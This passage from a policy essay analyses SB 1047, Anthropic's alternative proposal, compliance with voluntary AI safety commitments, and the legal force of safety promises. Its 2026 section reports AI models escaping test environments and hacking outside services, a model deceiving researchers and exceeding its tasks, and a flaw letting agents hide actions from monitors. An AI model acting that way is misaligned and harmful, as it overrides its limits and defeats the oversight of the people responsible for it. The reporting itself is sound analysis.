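On a panel that day, Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Butler and Fiefia, who were also on the panel, did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year. More than two years after Newsom's veto, Wiener's prediction about Congress was still correct.

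## Anthropic's proposal that companies publish their own plans and be held to them

In its letter of 21 August 2024 to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) agreed with Wiener about Congress, writing that federal agencies might in theory be best placed to handle catastrophic risks but that it doubted Congress would act in time. It also thought companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks on their own. Yet a month earlier it had refused to support SB 1047 as the bill then stood, even though it already did much of what the bill required and was happy with the results. Anthropic's case is therefore a good test of the supporters' argument.

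### A "reasonable burden" that Anthropic didn't want enforced

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. By then it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches. It called the policy a "reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a $100 million model, and noted that most frontier companies already had a similar plan. Anthropic therefore accepted the facts Wiener relied on.

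Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The July draft would have let the state sue for large penalties if it thought the tests in a developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) fell short of "reasonable assurance". Anthropic said nobody knew enough yet to judge this. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months writing the company's own policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities".

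Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) describes the difficulty of testing whether a model has a dangerous ability. Testers have to get the model's best performance out of it, for example with better instructions or some extra training, and they can never be sure they have succeeded. Anthropic also saw no clear line between trying extremely hard to draw out an ability and training the model to have it. Two careful teams could therefore stop at different points and report different results, and a law that required "adequate" testing would leave a court to decide who had stopped too early.

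The same post partly undercuts the letter, though. Anthropic saw "significant value" in deciding in advance which test results would be unacceptable, because a clear commitment makes it harder to relax standards under pressure to ship a product, though it admitted that such thresholds might be crude. It had also committed to testing any model trained with four times the computing power of the last one tested, and to retesting its most capable model every three months. A legislature could have copied that timetable without settling any scientific question. Anthropic's objection is much stronger when applied to deciding which test results are unacceptable.

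### The alternative

Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. The state would leave companies to choose their own precautions and make them pay if poor precautions contributed to a disaster. The proposal had three parts:

1. A company whose model cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would not set or enforce its content.
2. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to have, publish or follow an SSP, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
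3. After a catastrophe, the quality of the SSP would count in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. If a poor SSP had materially contributed, the company would share liability even if someone else had carried out the attack.

Anthropic described the second part slightly differently in its summary and in its detailed list of amendments. In the summary, the state would only make sure that companies published their SSPs and did not misrepresent whether they followed them, so a company could abandon its plan if it admitted doing so. In the detailed list, failing to "implement" the plan was itself grounds for action. The list is probably the better guide to what Anthropic proposed, since it was meant to become law.

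The hypothetical novice test shows how this would have worked. Suppose a developer's SSP says it will add a filter if access to the model raises novices' scores by more than 10 points. The scores rise by 15, and the developer releases the model without the filter. The state could act at once because the developer has broken its own plan. If the SSP had set the trigger at 30 points, the developer would have followed its plan, and the state could do nothing unless the danger was imminent. If someone later used the model in an attack, a court would ask whether a careful company would have chosen 30.

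Anthropic accepted the kind of liability that Meta and the Chamber coalition had fought. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker can't prevent that. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This was easier for Anthropic to accept than for Meta, since Anthropic does not publish its models' weights.

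### What the legislature accepted

The August amendments adopted much of Anthropic's proposal. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a rule requiring uniform prices for computing and AI models, and they let the quality of the SSP count in judging reasonable care. Anthropic had complained that a developer can't describe every test in detail before a training run that lasts months, and Calvin wrote that the amended bill required those details before release instead. The legislature refused other requests, keeping the identity checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

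In one respect the amended bill was softer than Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic would have let the state act, presumably with fines, against a company without an SSP before anyone was hurt. Under the final text, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the company to write one, but could not have fined it at that stage. The bill also would have banned misleading statements about an SSP only where they already violated another state law.

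In his August letter, Amodei placed the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. He worried that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred. He also worried that auditors would check compliance with every requirement, including "reasonable care", under binding state rules. For example, an auditor might have reported that the novice test used too few people. The developer would not have had to follow the advice, but it would have had to publish the criticism.

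Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though people have often described this letter as an endorsement. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, written from the supporters' side, says that Anthropic "dithered" over an earlier version and then came out in support. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei later described Anthropic as the only AI company that "felt positively in a very detailed way", which is closer to what he had written.

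### Three things that "making it law" can mean

Wiener's claim that the bill asked companies to do what they had promised conflates three kinds of law. A state can set the content of a safety practice, for example by requiring a novice test on at least 60 people and barring any model that raises scores by 10 points. It can require every developer to have some plan and follow it. Or it can require only that anything a developer says about its plan be true. The main objections to SB 1047 are much stronger against some of these kinds of law than others.

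| Objection | Fixing the content | Requiring some plan | Requiring honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody agrees on the right tests | Strong, because the state has to choose them | Weak, because the company chooses them | Mostly gone |
| Liability | A careful company might still fail the state's test | A company pays for breaking its own plan | An honest company has little to fear |
| Cost | State tests on top of the company's own | Small for a company that already has a plan | Mainly lawyers checking public statements |
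| This is a federal matter | Strong, because the state needs expert knowledge and other states may choose different tests | Weak, because one plan can satisfy several states | Weak, because states already police deceptive business claims |
| Companies need freedom to change | Strong | Weak if they can revise the plan | Mostly gone |

The table leaves out that any duty to follow a plan gives companies an incentive to promise less. Honesty rules can backfire in a similar way, because a company with no plan can comply by saying nothing. This is one reason Anthropic wanted companies both to publish their plans and to be held to them.

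SB 1047 contained all three kinds of law, although it set the content of a plan only loosely, by listing what an SSP had to cover and requiring reasonable care. Supporters were right that the companies had already promised to write plans, and those promises would have meant little if companies could ignore or misdescribe the plans. Most of the opponents' better arguments were about the state's power to judge whether a plan was good enough, which no company had promised to accept.

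Anthropic's proposal would have prevented lawsuits over plans that had hurt nobody, but after a catastrophe a court would still have had to decide whether the SSP fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". Anthropic had just said that the field had no established ones. It expected them to emerge as companies published their plans and learned from one another. If they had not emerged by the first disaster, the company on trial would have faced much the same uncertainty that the bill's critics complained about.

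Anthropic's alternative therefore leaves L large in the expression D + q × L + V, makes q matter only after a disaster, and keeps D and V small. A company that objected even to this would be harder to defend, because if it already had a plan, followed it and described it truthfully, nearly all the remaining cost would come from the chance that its plan helped cause a catastrophe.

### Whether the law can wait for the harm

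Many supporters thought deterrence was the wrong design for this kind of risk. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could spend $50 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $20 million in expected damages, and a developer that thinks only about money will not buy it.

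If the company could afford to pay for a disaster, the two figures would be the same and deterrence would work roughly as Anthropic hoped. But SB 1047 was meant for the largest disasters. Victims might also fail to prove which model an attacker had used, which would weaken the incentive further. Anthropic argued in July that its approach should appeal to honest skeptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril", but if they were wrong, most of the harm would fall on other people.

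The exception for imminent catastrophic risks was supposed to cover some of this. But someone in the state government has to learn of the danger in time, and Anthropic wanted to abolish the division that would have received the companies' documents. It also wanted to limit the whistleblower protections to reports of false statements or of a company breaking its own SSP, because it thought the broader wording could lead employees to leak trade secrets over matters barely related to catastrophe. Under its version, an employee who thought a model was dangerous even though the company had followed its plan would have had less protection for telling the Attorney General, although existing labor law would still have applied.

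This doesn't prove that enforcement before any harm would have worked better. Fining a company for a bad plan helps only if the state can recognise a bad plan, and Anthropic pointed out that the new division would have had no firsthand experience of building frontier models. Anthropic also saw a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes and push the whole industry into poor practices. The critics' case is strongest for glaring failures, such as running no biological tests, which an official could notice without knowing which tests are best.

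In August, Amodei wrote that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. If both estimates were right, the danger could arrive before anyone knew what rules to write. He called this the key dilemma of AI regulation and preferred rules that could adapt quickly.

### Whether companies would write weak plans

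The other criticism is that a company could promise very little. Anthropic accepted this within a month, when Amodei wrote in the August letter that transparency alone could leave companies free to "declare very weak safety and security practices" while risking only public disapproval. He also wanted "harder incentives", and suggested liability, private regulators or rules about insurance. Insurance might also help with the bankruptcy problem, because an insurer that expects to pay for part of a disaster has a reason to inspect the plan beforehand. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* later repeated the point about weak plans.

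The liability in Anthropic's proposal gave companies some reason to write a good plan, and the final text of SB 1047 added a comparison with the plans of similar developers. That comparison is less useful if every developer lowers its standards at once. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's later revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken theirs. A judge could still find the whole industry careless, as Learned Hand did with the tug owners, but only after the harm had occurred.

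Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill of 2025, partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Supporters of the earlier bill, which Anthropic had resisted, had made the same argument. By June 2026 Amodei thought that transparency laws were no longer enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing and auditing, and wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". In July 2024 his company had opposed giving California the power to enforce standards before any harm occurred. The change roughly matches his earlier prediction that detailed rules would become reasonable within two or three years, but he now asked for them because the risks had grown, and did not claim that the science of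 testing had caught up.

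## Whether developers kept their voluntary promises

Supporters of SB 1047 assumed that frontier developers tested and secured their models, held back dangerous ones, and would continue to do so. The business groups that cited the White House commitments against the bill relied on the same assumption, because a law adds little only if companies keep their promises without it. Few people had checked whether they did. In July 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the seven original White House signatories what they had done, and six replied.

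### Scores on the White House commitments

A year later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a fuller check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024: the original seven, eight more from September 2023, and Apple. Using the commitments' own wording, they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reported its safety evaluations. A company scored 1 on a question if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes, and 0 if they did not. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, about 76 percent. The whole team discussed the rest.

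The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of the 30 questions), and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Three of the commitments had close counterparts in SB 1047, and the table shows how the first seven companies to sign scored on them. "Testing" here means red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harmful things so the developer can find its weaknesses.

| Company | Testing | Security of model weights | Public reporting | All eight commitments |
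|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| Google | 67% | 33% | 86% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Amazon | 33% | 33% | 86% | 67% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 71% | 67% |
| Inflection | 0% | 0% | 43% | 37% |
| Average of all 16 | 35% | 23% | 64% | 53% |

One of the three testing questions was whether a company's tests covered every danger on the White House list, which included biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published enough to earn that point. Wiener correctly said in August 2024 that the large labs had promised to test for catastrophic risks, but an outsider could have confirmed tests for the full list at only two of them.

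The study gives 23 percent for the security of model weights in its results but 17 percent in its abstract. Palantir's score seems to account for the whole difference, since the abstract's figure fits a zero for Palantir, while the detailed table gives it full marks. Meta's zero is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it appears, because the commitment covered only unreleased weights and Meta publishes the weights of its main models.

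A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public. A company might have excellent security and sensibly say nothing about it. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a smaller company such as Inflection could argue that they had never applied to it.

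The scoring was generous in other ways. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produced either. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step and didn't deduct points for conduct that worked against the same goal.

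So the scores can't prove that any company broke its word, or show that a company did something because it had promised to. OpenAI itself said the commitments had "reinforced" what it already did. A legislator checking in 2024 whether the practice existed would have found good evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic, patchy evidence for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and very little for most of the others.

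According to Wang and colleagues, the signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The commitments were therefore meant to last until a law replaced them, which is hard to reconcile with the Chamber coalition's use of them as a reason not to pass one.

### Late frameworks and late safety reports

In Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By then the number of signatories had grown from 16 to 20. In November 2025 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. In the strongest of the Seoul promises, the companies said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.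 If a company has published no thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping that promise.

The 12 frameworks that did appear varied a good deal. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged them by standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent. The researchers allowed that low scores might be natural in a field this young, but a company that copied the best existing practice from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent. They also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. SB 1047 would have required a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check, so many of these companies would have had to write a better plan. The bill would have created that extra work, though a company that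 had promised in Seoul to be open about its safety plans has little reason to complain about it.

Some safety reports also came after the models they described:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on its abilities and tests, about three weeks later. Google's explanation was that the first release had been experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no safety report, and said that it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.
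- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months. The deadline passed without an announcement, and the new version came out in August. xAI's report on its Grok 4 model appeared that month too, several weeks after the model.

OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) the day after it released GPT-4.1. In it, the company promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed releases for which it had done so. The list included deep research, a tool that OpenAI had sold for about three weeks before publishing its safety report.

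A delay of three weeks probably did no harm in any of these cases. It matters more that Google and OpenAI both based their explanations on labels they had chosen themselves. SB 1047 would have used computing power and cost to determine which models it covered, and it would have required the assessment before release, even for releases the company called experimental. GPT-4.1 may have fallen below those thresholds, in which case OpenAI would have owed no report under the bill either.

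### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also changed how it might respond to competitive pressure. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions were that OpenAI first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

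OpenAI gave little reason for the clause beyond its heading, "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape". The reasoning is presumably that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness adds less danger than the first did. This also makes the third condition easier to meet than it sounds, because the worse the rival behaves, the less extra risk a developer adds by copying it. SB 1047 would have made that argument harder to rely on. The bill excused harm from information that people could find elsewhere, but it did not count other covered models as an alternative source.

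The same revision shortened the list of dangers for which OpenAI required mature tests and safeguards. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks, which the 2023 version had grouped with chemical and biological ones, to a list of subjects for further research. Under its criteria, a risk on the main list should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework altogether. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the reasoning for that unpersuasive and noted that the old framework's top level had included a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own beliefs. SB 1047 did not cover persuasion, but its list of critical harms included nuclear and radiological weapons, so a covered developer could not have stopped assessing those risks just by editing its own policy.

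The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the planned safeguards against misuse were a step in a sensible direction, but that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The revision also added a promise of separate reports on whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

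### Anthropic gives up its unconditional pledge

Anthropic's change was larger. Its 2023 policy had committed it to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, explains that the old policy had promised to bring risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

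Anthropic changed its promise mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it thought the situation likely enough to change the promise in advance.

In a post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger level. The problem was worst in biology, where the models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic therefore could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either, and laboratory studies took so long that newer models were out before the results were in. Second, the federal government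 had lost interest in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the protections in the old policy. RAND, a research institute, had reported that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

GovAI relays another justification, which is more critical of the old policy. Reaching a higher danger level would have triggered very costly precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Any rule that starts from a company's own findings has this problem, and SB 1047 had some of it too, because it left the testing and the assessment to the developer.

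The new policy is stricter in some respects. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review that report with little or nothing redacted. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will grade itself on.

Much of the criticism was about whether Anthropic had really made the old promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter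 quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said a developer would delay its models if that was needed to get safeguards in place. The commenter thought it would be "kinda weird" if that had meant a delay only when everybody else was delaying too.

Both are probably right. Anyone who read closely could find the exception, but the headline version left it out, and that was the version legislators mostly heard in 2024.

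Anthropic has kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. It described the April changes in version 3.1 as minor clarifications. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

### What the freedom to change was worth

In 2024 outsiders could only guess at V, the value to a company of being free to change its practice. The revisions come closest to measuring it. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted public criticism in order to loosen a promise, and both did so for the case where a rival releases a dangerous model while they are still bound by their own rules.

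A hypothetical developer shows how much the freedom to drop a voluntary rule (V) could be worth. It earns $10 billion a year from its models, and it estimates a 1 in 20 chance each year that its own policy will make it hold back a new model for three months while a rival sells a comparable one. If the delay costs it a fifth of that quarter's revenue, it loses $500 million. The freedom to drop the rule is therefore worth about $25 million a year, compared with perhaps $3 million for an audit and the paperwork. A company could sincerely say that it already did everything the bill required and still have a strong financial reason to oppose it.

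If a law also binds the rival, the rival is less likely to ship the dangerous model, and the developer will less often want to drop the rule. If that halves the chance to 1 in 40, V falls to $12.5 million. V would not fall to zero, since a rival might be abroad or might ignore the law.

SB 1047 let developers revise their safety and security protocols, so dropping a promise to pause would not by itself have been a violation. A competitor's conduct would not have excused a developer for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although a court could still have compared the developer's plan with its competitors' plans.

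The revisions undermine the industry's 2024 argument against the bill, that promises were enough, more than they cast doubt on the companies' good faith. Anthropic now said that it could not promise the most important things on its own. It thought the best remedy was to have third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case was good enough, possibly under national regulation. Bengio and Hinton had made a similar argument to California's leaders in 2024, warning that competition would weaken voluntary promises.

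### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence on the other side came a few months later, when OpenAI stopped work it badly wanted to do. During a test in July 2026, its models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately suspended runs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

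On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical" for cyberattacks, the top danger level in its framework. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

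The second pause followed another escape. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the research systems, and the agents found ways to escape their test environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

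Late that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that pausing training and holding back models were now part of how it paces development.

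Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into outside organisations during tests.

OpenAI wrote that these steps came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches. It did not say that anyone had ordered it to stop, and it stopped while its competitors carried on, which Anthropic had declined in February to promise to do. This suggests that a company can do more than it is willing to promise, which is the industry's best reply to the claim that a weaker policy proves weaker conduct.

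The reply is weaker because the pauses came after the failures and the earlier voluntary monitoring was incomplete. According to OpenAI's account of August, its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. SB 1047 might not have closed that gap either. Its duty to assess a model for critical harm began only when a developer used the model for something beyond training and evaluation, and the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation. The bill's cybersecurity and shutdown duties would have applied earlier, but they were meant mainly to prevent theft and to stop runs when necessary.

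OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose models attack other companies can expect lawsuits. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until 2027. The pauses may still have been sincere, and these pressures support the view that companies have their own reasons to be careful. But those reasons are strongest for failures that customers and victims can see. If a model gave a few people useful advice on growing a virus and nobody else noticed, it would hurt sales much less, at least until one of them used the advice.

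In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, this time to add safeguards across training as well as release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that in July, the month of the attack, OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

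Outsiders have examined OpenAI's precautions more closely than they could in 2024, when Wang and colleagues had only published documents to work from. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

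## What legal force a public safety promise has

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 set a penalty for breaking them. A company that broke one could still have faced a lawsuit, because older laws on deception, investment, contracts and negligence apply to AI developers much as they do to other companies. If those laws already made the promises enforceable, SB 1047 would have added less than its supporters or opponents thought.

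Suppose a developer writes on its website, "Before we release any new model, we test whether it could help someone make biological weapons." It then skips the test on one model to get ahead of a rival. The table shows who could sue and what they would have to prove.

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law on deception | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices |
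| California law on deception | The Attorney General and local prosecutors; consumers who lost money | The statement was likely to mislead the public; consumers must also show that it cost them money |
| Securities fraud | Investors who traded; the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that it caused their loss |
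| Contract | The other party to the contract | The promise was part of the contract, and the company broke it |
| Negligence | Injured people | The company was careless and so caused the injury; the broken promise is only evidence |

### Misleading the public

The FTC would not have to show that the developer meant to deceive anyone. The promise on the website became false on the day of the release, so the argument would mostly be about whether the promise mattered to customers. Someone who pays $20 a month for help with spreadsheets may never have thought about biological weapons, but a hospital choosing a supplier might have.

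A deception case gets much weaker if the developer wrote that it "aims to" test every model, because skipping one test doesn't make that false. A promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company didn't intend to keep it when making it. A developer can also change its framework before releasing a model, as long as it publishes the change. The FTC has objected when companies loosened a privacy policy and applied the new terms to data they had already collected, but a safety framework has no obvious equivalent of that data.

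A company's first case also tends to end without a fine, because the FTC can usually seek fines only when a company breaks an existing FTC order or a specific rule. After hackers broke into the hotel chain Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009, the FTC sued, partly because the company had claimed in its privacy policy to take reasonable care of customers' data. Wyndham settled in 2015, accepting a 20-year order with regular security audits but paying no fine.

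State prosecutors are in a stronger position. In California they can ask for up to $2,500 per violation the first time, and if a court counted each of 100,000 subscribers as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million. They can also sue over statements made outside advertisements. In 1998 Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike over its claims about conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of which it had made in press releases and letters to university presidents. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that false advertising law could apply to such statements, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. California's voters limited private suits in 2004, and Kasky couldn't bring that case now because he had not lost any money himself.

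On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*) sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi 2026, in *Scoop*). Millions of people use the chatbot, so the attorneys general will find it easier to show that the statements mattered to consumers than they would with a promise about weapons tests.

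### Investors

Courts often dismiss investors' lawsuits over broad statements of principle. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned for breaking the company's ethics code, which the company had praised in public. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, calling the code "inherently aspirational". Investors have more success when they sue over specific claims. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims that its safety record was better than the industry average. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

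This route matters more as AI developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration papers without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A sensible lawyer will therefore write in those papers that the company may change its safety framework at any time. That warning informs investors but makes the promise less useful to everyone else. Investors also sue over the price of their shares, so they have no claim if a broken promise never affects the price.

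### Contracts

An old English case is a clear example of a court holding a company to a public promise. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product three times a day for two weeks, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a smoke ball, used it as directed for about two months and caught influenza. The company refused to pay, arguing that the advertisement was mere sales talk and that it couldn't have made a contract with the whole world. The Court of Appeal made it pay because it had named a sum and the steps a customer had to take, and the bank deposit showed that it was serious.

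A typical safety framework has none of these features. The company doesn't offer a specific reader anything in return for a specific action, and it usually says it can revise the text. Consumer terms of service also tend to exclude promises made elsewhere.

A large customer can fix this by writing the testing promise into its own contract, and could then sue if the developer skipped the test. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations, according to a summary of his post. A government can do the same when it buys AI services, and in the US the False Claims Act adds a penalty for federal contractors. A contractor that knowingly lies about meeting an important condition of a federal contract can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who knows about the lie can sue on the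 government's behalf. But such a contract covers only what the buyer asks for, and a hospital buying a chatbot is unlikely to ask for tests of weapons risks.

### Evidence of carelessness

If someone used the untested model in an attack, the victims could show the jury the developer's own policy. In a 1968 case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's safety rules. Such rules don't set the legal standard, so a company can break its policy without being negligent, or be negligent while following a poor one.

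Revising a promise helps a company less here than under the other laws. If the developer had deleted the testing rule a month before the release, it would not have broken its policy, but the victims could still use the old version to show that the developer knew about the test and could afford to run it. The developer could answer, perhaps truthfully, that it dropped the test because it didn't work.

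Negligence is therefore the best of these routes against a company that quietly lowers its standards, but it can be used only after somebody is hurt. None of these laws lets an official demand a better plan from a company that has honestly described a weak one. SB 1047 would have partly added that power by requiring reasonable care and letting the Attorney General seek a court order.

### The White House accord of September 2026

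Six companies made a new set of public promises on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. Some commentators call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". That is the same document's subtitle, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains. The signers agreed on four layers of control:

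1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

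The accord has no legal force of its own, and Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks compared it with the agreements that committee negotiates, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official said a government lawyer would immediately strike out both words, because nobody can prove a statement worded that way false. The companies use "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

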